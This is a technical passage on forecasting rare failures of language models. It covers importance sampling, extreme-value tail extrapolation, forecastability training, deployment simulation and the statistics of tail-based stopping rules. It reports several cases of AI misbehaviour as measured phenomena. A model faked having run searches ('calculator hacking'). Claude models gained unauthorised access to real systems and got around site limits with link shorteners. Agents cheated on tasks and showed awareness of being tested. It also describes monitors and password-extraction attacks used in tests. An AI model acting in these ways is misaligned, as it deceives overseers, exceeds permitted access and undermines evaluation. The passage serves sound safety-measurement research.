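None of these studies shows that the methods work for long reasoning or for agents that take many steps. Angell and colleagues tested single requests to models that don't reason before answering, and the longest outputs in Yang and colleagues' main tests were 50 tokens. In principle, importance sampling can be used in both cases. For a reasoning model, the weight covers the reasoning as well as the answer. For a conversation, testers need a simulated user. If that user behaves the same way with both models, its probabilities cancel out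 of the weight.

Long outputs are a practical obstacle because the weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token the model writes. If the tested model gives each token in a reply 1.01 times the probability that the second model does, the weight is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. Angell and colleagues' option of switching back to the tested model stops this growth because the ratio for each later token is then 1. That suits failures that depend on the first few words, such as whether a reply opens with a refusal, but an agent might go wrong an hour into a task, long after the switch.

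Checking the estimates would also be expensive. Measuring a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10 percent would take a million runs. If each run of an agent took ten minutes, that would be 19 years of running time. Testers could run many copies at once, but they would still have to pay for every run and judge the results.

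## Predicting failures in deployment from a small test

Testers who can estimate the failure probability of each test prompt still have to predict what will happen on other prompts. A busy service may receive a million prompts for every one tested, and the worst of these will probably be worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, try to predict how much worse. Their method measures how quickly the highest failure probabilities rise as a test gets larger, and assumes that they keep rising in the same way.

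### A straight line in the tail

Suppose testers could rank all possible prompts by how likely they are to cause a failure. The 1-in-100 prompt would be the one at the 99th percentile, so one prompt in 100 is at least as likely to cause a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough estimate of the failure probability for the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 prompts. To predict the worst of 100,000 prompts, testers need the failure probability of the 1-in-100,000 prompt, which is probably not in the test.

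Failure probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because they span many orders of magnitude and cannot exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore turn each probability *p* into a score:

*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, 0.4 for 50 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent. It has no upper or lower limit, and every score converts back to a valid probability.

Let *S*(*s*) be the share of prompts that score above *s*. The method assumes that, for high scores,

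ln *S*(*s*) = *as* + *b*

where *a* is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Testers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. If *Q*(*n*) is the score of the 1-in-*n* prompt, then *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*, which gives

−ln *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues print the last line with −*b* in place of +*b*, which doesn't follow from the line before. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the correct form. Since −ln *p* = *e*⁻ˢ, converting the score back to a probability produces a power law:

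−ln *p* = *Kn*⁻ᶜ

Here *K* = *e*^(*b*/*a*) and *c* = −1/*a*. Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, 10⁻ᶜ.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the highest draw is below *x* is exp(−*e*^(−(*x*−*μ*)/*β*)). If this describes the highest of *m* scores, the chance that a single score is below *x* is the *m*th root of this expression. For large *x*, the chance that a score is above *x* is then about (1/*m*)*e*^(−(*x*−*μ*)/*β*), and its logarithm is a straight line in *x* with slope −1/*β*.

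Jones and colleagues support the assumption that the scores belong to the Gumbel family only with an analogy. A language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a power law during training, which is a form of optimisation, and picking the worst of *n* prompts is a cruder form. Even if the scores do belong to that family, the logarithm of their tail may not be close enough to a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the normal distribution also leads to a Gumbel maximum, yet the logarithm of its tail curves steadily downwards. A line fitted to a short stretch of that curve would predict failure probabilities that are too high further out.

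The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the test is large enough to reach the part of the tail where the line holds.

### A worked example

Suppose the 1-in-100 prompt has a failure probability of 0.000001 and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has a failure probability of 0.0001. The values of −ln *p* are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds.

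| Prompt | −ln *p* | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The fitted values are *a* ≈ −5.7 and *b* ≈ −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give the 1-in-100 prompt a failure probability of 98.6 percent, although that prompt was one of the two points used to fit the line.

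Testers can use the same line to estimate how many prompts fail more often than some threshold. In this example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would fail at least a tenth of the time. Testers can also estimate the chance of at least one failure. If users sent 100,000 prompts once each, that chance would be about 12 percent, even though the worst of those prompts would typically fail only about 2 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high when no single prompt was very likely to fail.

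Small errors in the measured probabilities grow as the line extends. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a failure probability of 0.00005 instead, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would fall from 1.7 to 0.6 percent. With a probability of 0.0002, the forecast would rise to 3.9 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 kinds of harmful information. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts as the test and tried to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, which had not had safety training.

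For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model, which treats the scores of all prompts as normally distributed. Its forecasts depend mostly on ordinary prompts, whereas the straight line uses only the ten worst. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
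| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude in tests with 100 prompts to 1.3 in tests with 1,000, but the log-normal forecasts hardly improved.

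The straight line underestimated the highest failure probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues take 50 percent as the mark of an unbiased method, but that may not be the right standard. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the worst of *n* prompts has a 63 percent chance of being worse than the 1-in-*n* prompt, because 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ approaches 1 − 1/*e*. A forecast that matched the 1-in-*n* prompt exactly would therefore be too low 63 percent of the time. At 34 percent, the straight line tends to overestimate the failure probability of the 1-in-*n* prompt. Developers deciding whether a model is safe would usually prefer this to an underestimate.

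Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because this can be computed from a model's token probabilities in a single pass. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the results are better evidence of how well the extrapolation works than of how often the models fail. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any output that contained the key word. The method correctly predicted whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50 percent in three cases out of four.

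They also tried the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities. Multiple-choice questions tested whether the model would choose actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The straight-line forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. But when no system prompt in the small test had made the model favour the bad action, which is when developers most need a forecast, the errors were closer, at 14 and 18 points.

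The forecasts in these experiments covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. A developer who used 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of a billion would have to extrapolate to a million times as many.

### Prediction for unseen prompts

Angell and colleagues addressed the problem of the fixed answer by using their importance sampling estimates, which count any output that a judge labels harmful. They took the 7,725 rewrites of StrongREJECT requests and split them at random, using 30 percent for evaluation and treating the other 70 percent as deployment. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is

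1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ

If one evaluation prompt in 1,000 fails more than 20 percent of the time, a set of 500 new prompts has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one that does. Angell and colleagues found that predictions from the evaluation set closely matched results on the deployment set at a range of thresholds.

This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set. The deployment set was only a little more than twice as large as the evaluation set, so predictions required little extrapolation. With a random split, almost every request would have had some of its 25 rewrites in each set. The results therefore support predictions about new wordings of requests already tested, but give much less information about new requests. If testers take *F* directly from the evaluation set, the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest failure probability already seen. To predict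 higher probabilities, they need a fitted tail like the straight line.

### Whether ten prompts can show the shape of a tail

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined how reliably researchers can measure the shape of a tail. The usual measure is the tail index, which is zero if the logarithm of the tail is a straight line, positive if the tail falls more slowly than that, and negative if there is a hard upper limit. Zhou tested whether the index could separate models with similar average toxicity, both overall and over their most toxic tenth of outputs. The study used four open models, one completion for each of 30,000 prompts, and an automatic toxicity classifier.

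In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to the inputs of Qwen 2.5 3B seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference about a thirtieth as large. The curve fitted to the pilot data had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 prompts in the tail for each model, or about 31,400 prompts per model if the tail is the top 5 percent.

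Jones and colleagues assume that the index is zero instead of estimating it, so this objection doesn't apply directly to their method. But it does mean that they can't use their ten highest scores to check whether the assumption is right. By the formula Zhou uses, an index estimated from ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.3. In the worked example, with the same two measured points, changing the index to −0.2 would lower the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt from 1.7 to 0.2 percent, and changing it to +0.2 would raise the forecast to 17 percent.

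Zhou also found that the choice of scale could create a false heavy tail. The toxicity classifier gave scores between 0 and 1, and the worst outputs clustered near 1. On this scale, the fitted indices were between 0.9 and 1.2, although the curve fitted poorly for three of the four models. Zhou then converted each score *x* to ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which has no upper limit, and used only the top 1 percent. The fits passed, and the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0.

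The score that Jones and colleagues use has no upper limit either, so it should avoid this mistake. The corrected indices are also fairly close to zero, the value these researchers assume. This gives their assumption modest support, because toxicity scores for single completions may behave differently from failure probabilities. Schwarzer and Niekum examined four other measures on about a million real conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly between measures and with the size of the test.

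### Failure types missing from the test

A more serious problem arises when deployment contains a type of failure that the test missed. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82 percent chance of containing none of these. In the worked example, the testers would then predict a failure rate of 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000 prompts, but about 20 of those prompts would have a failure rate of 90 percent. The testers might not be able to detect this problem from the ten highest scores, which could still lie on a straight line.

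Schwarzer and Niekum break the error in forecasting the worst score into parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − missing-type term + remainder

The rank term comes from fitting a line to a few ranked scores and comparing it with a single maximum. With ten scores, it makes forecasts too high on average for any realistic size of deployment, which helps explain why Jones and colleagues got more overestimates than underestimates. The curvature term depends on how the tail bends, and lowers the forecast if the tail falls more slowly than a straight line. The missing-type term applies when a rare, severe type of failure occurs in deployment but not in the test. It can easily outweigh the rank term, so a method that usually overestimates can then give a forecast that is far too low.

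### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. At each training step, they divide a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and compare its forecasts with the actual ranked scores in the deployment set. The training loss, which they call the forecastability loss, is

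Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*Q̂*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ)²

where *Y*ⱼ is the *j*th highest score in the deployment set, *Q̂*ⱼ is its forecast and *w*ⱼ is a weight. The sum covers only the ranks for which the line has to extend beyond the test set. Both the forecasts and the actual scores depend on the model's weights, so gradient descent can reduce the gap between them.

On its own, this loss often made models worse. Forecasts tend to be too high, and a model can make them accurate by failing more often. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any part of the gradient that would raise a prompt's risk. They also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary tasks.

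In the language model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B received a secret one-token password and an instruction not to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and a few were highly effective attacks optimised for that password. The researchers set the proportions so that a small test would usually contain none of the highly effective attacks and a deployment set would almost always contain some. They then tested the model on passwords not seen in training.

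Forecastability training reduced the squared error in the forecast of the worst log-probability about 60-fold, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. With a final correction to the forecasts, the reduction in squared error was about 75-fold. Ordinary fine-tuning to reduce leaks, correcting the original model's forecasts, and the two together all gave less than a 20-fold reduction. Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely, but forecastability training changed the model's predictions on ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

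In the other experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid without stepping on traps, which appeared in only about 0.15 percent of layouts. Forecastability training had a less clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning here. It reduced forecast error 14-fold, compared with 15-fold for ordinary fine-tuning, but after a final correction to the forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively. Forecastability training also improved the agent's worst results more.

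These are small, artificial tests, and the effect was smaller in a trial with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The final test also used the same types of rare failure as training, with new passwords or layouts. The experiments show that a model can learn to make a known type of failure easier to forecast. They don't test whether forecasts become more reliable when a type of failure absent from training appears in deployment, which was the original problem.

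### Replaying real use

Developers can also make the test resemble deployment as closely as possible and count the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then labels the replies, and the share that contain a given type of misbehaviour is the forecast rate for that type. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

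Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast how often several GPT-5 models would show 20 types of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts did so in seven. The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

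For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any type would have been about 2.5-fold.

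OpenAI used a version of this method for GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. To keep the model from acting on live systems, OpenAI had another language model simulate the results of its commands, with help from a reconstructed copy of the code. A monitor rated the model's behaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. If the flags are independent, these counts are consistent with a reduction of about 30 to 70 percent. Flags for searching for credentials became more common, even though the total fell.

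Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one task in 18,000, even if the monitor missed no cases. The replay also imitated real work imperfectly. When a judge compared GPT-6 Astra's simulated work with the original, it mistook the simulation for the original 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart. On 9.6 percent of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in serious flags remained after excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness.

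Deployment simulation measures average rates under realistic conditions and needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. But it can't count failures too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million would probably miss. Extrapolation can in principle estimate how often such failures happen, because it uses prompts that have a small chance of producing a failure even if none occurs. Developers could combine the two methods by estimating failure probabilities for a sample of replayed conversations and then extrapolating the tail. They would still miss failures that arise only when a new model or a new tool changes how people use the system.

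### Failures found in very large numbers of runs

A failure rate can depend heavily on which runs testers count. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found all four incidents but no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million.

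In all four incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A test in a properly isolated environment would have contained no examples of this situation, so there would have been nothing to extrapolate from.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe failures on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

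To forecast failures like these with the straight-line method, testers would have had to name each behaviour in advance and measure its probability. Few would have thought to include link shorteners. A search through transcripts can find behaviours that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar accidents during testing, but Anthropic will need realistic copies of websites for its tests to keep revealing such behaviour.

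## Stopping on the worst case, a quantile or a tail average

After estimating a failure probability for every prompt in a test, testers still have to decide whether training can stop. They can use the average or a summary that depends more on the worst prompts. This choice can change which of two checkpoints looks safer.

### Six rules on the same prompts

Suppose a test has *N* = 1,000 prompts, and prompt *i* has failure probability *p*ᵢ. At checkpoint A, 980 prompts fail 0.1 percent of the time, 15 fail 5 percent of the time and 5 fail 60 percent of the time. At checkpoint B, every prompt fails 1 percent of the time. For now, assume that testers know these probabilities exactly.

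| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ | 0.47% | 1% |
| Any-of-10 rate | (1/*N*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)¹⁰] | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| 99th percentile | smallest *v* such that at least 99% of prompts have *p*ᵢ ≤ *v* | 5% | 1% |
| Worst category | highest average of *p*ᵢ within any one category | 7.6% | 1% |
| Tail average, worst 1% | mean of the 0.01*N* highest *p*ᵢ | 32.5% | 1% |
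| Maximum | highest *p*ᵢ | 60% | 1% |

A developer who ranked checkpoints by the average or the any-of-10 rate would keep A. The other four rules favour B.

The worst-category figure is based on testers sorting the prompts into 20 topics of 50, with all 20 of A's hard prompts in one topic. If each topic contained one of them, the worst category's failure rate would be only 1.3 percent. This rule therefore depends on whether the categories group the failures together.

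The 99th percentile doesn't depend on how high the failure rates above it are. If A's five worst prompts began to fail every time, the 99th percentile would still be 5 percent. A small change in the chosen percentile can also change the result sharply, since A's 98th percentile is 0.1 percent and its 99.6th is 60 percent.

The tail average would rise from 32.5 to 52.5 percent with the change in the five worst prompts, but it leaves out the other 99 percent of prompts. If the 980 easy prompts began to fail 4 percent of the time, the overall average would rise ninefold, to 4.3 percent, but the tail average would not change.

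The maximum failure rate depends on a single prompt, and adding prompts to a test can raise it but never lower it. If a model fails 60 percent of the time on 0.5 percent of all possible prompts, a test of 100 random prompts has a 61 percent chance of including none of those prompts, and a test of 1,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. A developer who has to keep the maximum below 5 percent would find a short test easier to pass.

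The any-of-10 rate is nearly the same for a prompt that fails 60 percent of the time and one that always fails, because both will almost certainly fail at least once in ten attempts. Nearly half of A's 2.1 percent comes from the easy prompts.

### Defining the tail average

The tail average is also known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a name from finance, where a quantile of losses is the value at risk. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, use it to steer image generators away from rare bad outputs. Their formula, with *s* for the share of worst cases, is

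tail average = min over *η* of {*η* + (1/*s*) × mean of max(*p*ᵢ − *η*, 0)}

The minimum occurs when *η* is the quantile, which is 5 percent for checkpoint A. The five worst prompts exceed it by 55 percentage points each, so the mean excess over all 1,000 prompts is 0.275 points. Dividing by 0.01 gives 27.5, and adding 5 gives 32.5 percent.

A simpler definition takes the mean of all values at or above the quantile. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses this definition to compare social harms from language models. The two definitions agree when scores rarely tie, which should be true of the scores in *SHARP*. At checkpoint A, however, 20 prompts are at or above 5 percent, and their mean is only 18.8 percent.

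A tail average is informative only if testers have several outputs per prompt or a graded score for each output. Suppose they draw one output for each of 1,000 prompts, label it 0 or 1, and find five failures. The worst 1 percent is ten outputs, five of them failures, so the tail average is 50 percent. Any model with five failures would get the same result, because the tail average here is just the overall failure rate of 0.5 percent divided by 0.01.

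### What an average guarantees about the tail

The worst share *s* of prompts adds *s* times the tail average to the overall average, and the other prompts cannot add less than zero. Therefore

tail average ≤ average / *s*

For the worst 10 percent of prompts at checkpoint A, the bound is 4.7 percent and the true value is 3.8 percent. For the worst 1 percent, the bound is 47 percent and the true value is 32.5 percent. For the single worst prompt, the bound is 473 percent. The bound rules nothing out once *s* is no larger than the average.

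The bound can also reject a good model. Developers who know only the average failure rate would need it to be 0.05 percent or lower to ensure that the worst 1 percent of prompts fail no more than 5 percent of the time. Checkpoint B would be rejected because its average is 1 percent, 20 times that limit, even though its tail average is also 1 percent and meets the 5 percent target.

A quantile is never higher than the tail average beyond it, so the same bound applies to quantiles. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) compared this bound with a method that bounds the quantile directly, using a model that labels objects in photographs and a loss between 0 and 1. The bound based on the mean guaranteed only that a chosen upper quantile of the loss was below 0.968, while the direct method guaranteed that it was below 0.166. The actual loss at that quantile was below 0.16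 in both cases.

Readers can still use the bound to interpret published averages. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8 percent. Its 25 rates must add up to about 20 percent, so it cannot have cheated in much more than 20 percent of runs in any scenario. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. With that average, either model could have cheated in every run of one scenario. Gemini 4 Neon, at 8 percent, could have cheated in every run of two scenarios.

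The tracker's front page gives only averages, but Faisal reports that Gray Swan also publishes its data for each model and environment. The 25 scenarios take place in 11 environments, so the result for one environment can still combine a bad scenario with a good one. The samples are also small. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, and an agent that cheats on a variant 10 percent of the time would get through all five runs without cheating 59 percent of the time. Even the overall rate for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

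An average over attempts can also hide differences between attackers. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts to break models succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26 percent, broke a model at least once. The second figure is more useful to a company worried about how many people could get a harmful reply.

### Whether averages and tail averages rank models differently

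Checkpoints A and B are an extreme case, but the *SHARP* results show how far the two measures diverge in practice. Abhishek and colleagues gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Three language models scored each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. Each of these harms has a score *h* between 0 and 1, and the risk of a reply is the sum of −ln(1 − *h*) over all four. The tail average covers the worst 5 percent of prompts, about 45 of them.

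| Model | Average risk | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

The main results of Abhishek and colleagues contain no example of their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Wherever one model's tail average is at least twice another's, its average risk is at least 2.8 times as high. Ranking all 11 models by average risk or by tail average gives the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. Their average risks are almost equal, and their tail averages differ by 8 percent, which could be noise. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the prompts, they could reliably separate 80 percent of pairs, and the rest were mostly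 close neighbours.

The results show that risk becomes more concentrated in the tail as the average falls. The worst 5 percent of prompts account for 53 percent of total risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safer model (0.05 × 1.69/0.158), compared with 19 percent for Llama 3.1 405B.

The size of the gaps depends on the scale. When Abhishek and colleagues combined the four harms into a score between 0 and 1, 10 of the 11 models had tail averages between 0.96 and 1. The logarithm spreads those scores out by giving great weight to differences near the top. A quantile would rank the models in the same order on either scale, but an average or a tail average might not.

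Another reason for caution is that two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 11 models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, though the judges did not know which model had written each reply. A refusal can also get a low risk score without helping the user. The researchers therefore suggest sorting models into tiers and excluding those above a chosen tail average, rather than ranking them exactly. Developers could treat checkpoints the same way.

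### How many prompts a tail rule needs

To bound a quantile, testers need enough prompts that at least one probably falls at or beyond it. The chance that *n* independent prompts all fall below the 99th percentile of failure probability is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at *n* = 299. With 299 prompts, testers can be 95 percent confident that the highest failure probability in the test is at or above the 99th percentile. If that highest value is 5 percent, at least 99 percent of prompts from the same source probably fail no more than 5 percent of the time. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with the same confidence would take about 3,000 prompts, and the 99.99th about 30,000.

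With more prompts, testers no longer have to use the highest value as the upper bound. They can use the second highest with 473 prompts and the fifth highest with 1,000. If checkpoint A's 1,000 prompts were a random sample, its measured 99th percentile would be 5 percent, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound on that percentile would be its fifth-highest value, 60 percent. With 2,000 prompts in the same proportions, the bound would be the thirteenth-highest value, which is 5 percent.

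These figures are numbers of prompts, and each prompt also needs many outputs. To be 95 percent confident that one prompt fails less than 5 percent of the time, testers need 59 outputs without a failure. For 299 prompts, that comes to 17,641 outputs, and testers need more if they also want to limit the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion about at least one prompt.

Snell and colleagues generalise this reasoning to many rules at once. They write each rule as a weighted average of quantiles:

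*R* = ∫ *ψ*(*u*) *Q*(*u*) d*u*

Here *Q*(*u*) is the quantile at level *u*, and *ψ* is a weight. For the average, the weight is 1 everywhere. For a quantile, it is concentrated at a single point. For a tail average, it is 1/*s* over the worst share *s* and zero elsewhere.

Their method sorts the observed losses and calculates, for each one, the smallest share of the population that could plausibly lie at or below it. These limits all hold at once with 95 percent confidence, whatever the distribution of losses. Together they give a pessimistic curve for *Q*, from which testers can get a bound for any rule in the family, even if they change the rule after seeing the data.

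Bounding the tail average takes many prompts, because the part of the curve beyond the highest observed loss has to be counted at the worst possible loss. Suppose that none of 1,000 prompts ever fails. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 percent of all prompts could still fail every time. Those prompts would make up 30 percent of the worst 1 percent, so the upper bound on the tail average is 30 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take about 6,000 prompts without a failure.

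In Snell and colleagues' photograph test, the best method guaranteed a mean loss of at most 0.055, and the actual mean was 0.048. For the tail average over the worst tenth, the best guarantee was 0.419 and the actual value was 0.207. Two older methods gave similar guarantees of about 0.45, but two others gave much looser ones of 0.97 and 1.

The choice of bound matters for averages too. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest, adds √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the measured average, where *n* is the number of outputs and *δ* is the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 outputs and a *δ* of 5 percent, it adds 3.9 percentage points. If five of those outputs are failures, the resulting bound on the failure rate is 4.4 percent, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 1.05 percent.

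### How noise distorts the worst prompts

Real testers have estimates, not exact probabilities, and an estimate can be high because the prompt is bad or by chance. A rule that selects the highest estimates therefore also selects prompts whose estimates are high by chance. The table shows what testers would find on average with ten outputs per prompt.

| Measure | A, true | A, estimated | B, true | B, estimated |
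|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.47% | 0.47% | 1% | 1% |
| 99th percentile | 5% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Tail average, worst 1% | 32.5% | 36.5% | 1% | 14% |
| Maximum | 60% | 77% | 1% | 21% |

At checkpoint B, every prompt has the same failure probability, but a few fail twice in ten outputs by chance, so the measured tail average is 14 times too high. The 99th percentile no longer distinguishes the checkpoints. A developer who waited for B's measured maximum to fall below 5 percent would have to keep training until almost no prompt failed once in ten outputs.

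Testers can correct most of this by drawing new outputs from the prompts that looked worst. For B, the new outputs would fail 1 percent of the time, which is the true rate. For A, they would fail about 31 percent of the time, slightly below the true tail average of 32.5 percent, because some of the ten prompts looked worst only by chance. The first estimate is too high and the second too low, so the true value should lie between them.

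Drawing more outputs doesn't correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the judge always labels safe replies to one of A's easy prompts as unsafe. The average rises only from 0.47 to 0.57 percent, but the tail average rises from 32.5 to 42 percent, and the maximum becomes 100 percent. Random false alarms are also concentrated in the tail when testers draw only a few outputs per prompt. With many outputs, these false alarms raise the estimates for all safe prompts by about the same amount. People can check the few prompts that determine the result, which is much less work than checking the whole test.

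A judge that is less ready to flag outputs can miss more failures. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, repeatedly revised an automated monitor for cheating by AI agents to reduce false positives, then estimated how much cheating it missed from cases that people had identified. Because the monitor can miss some cheating, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Random misses would do limited damage to a tail rule. If the judge missed half of all failures at random, a prompt that fails 60 percent of the time would still stand out, with a measured rate of 30 percent. But if the judge never recognised one kind of failure, prompts that always failed in that way would appear never to fail.

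### Lucky checkpoints

Repeated testing creates an error in the opposite direction. Suppose developers stop at the first checkpoint with no more than ten failures in 1,000 outputs, and the model's true average failure rate stays at 1.5 percent. Each checkpoint then has about a 12 percent chance of passing. If the developers test 20 checkpoints with new outputs each time, the chance that at least one passes is over 90 percent. They would then stop and report a failure rate of 1 percent or less.

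A model can pass a tail rule by chance because these rules often depend on few outputs. Suppose a rule requires no failures in ten outputs on each of five known hard prompts. A model that fails on each prompt 5 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance of passing. Over 20 checkpoints with that failure rate, the chance of at least one pass rises to 80 percent.

The simplest remedy is to retest the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it. In the first example, the lucky checkpoint would have only a 12 percent chance of passing a second test of the same size. If it fails and training resumes, developers need a new set of prompts for the next retest, or they will again be choosing by luck.

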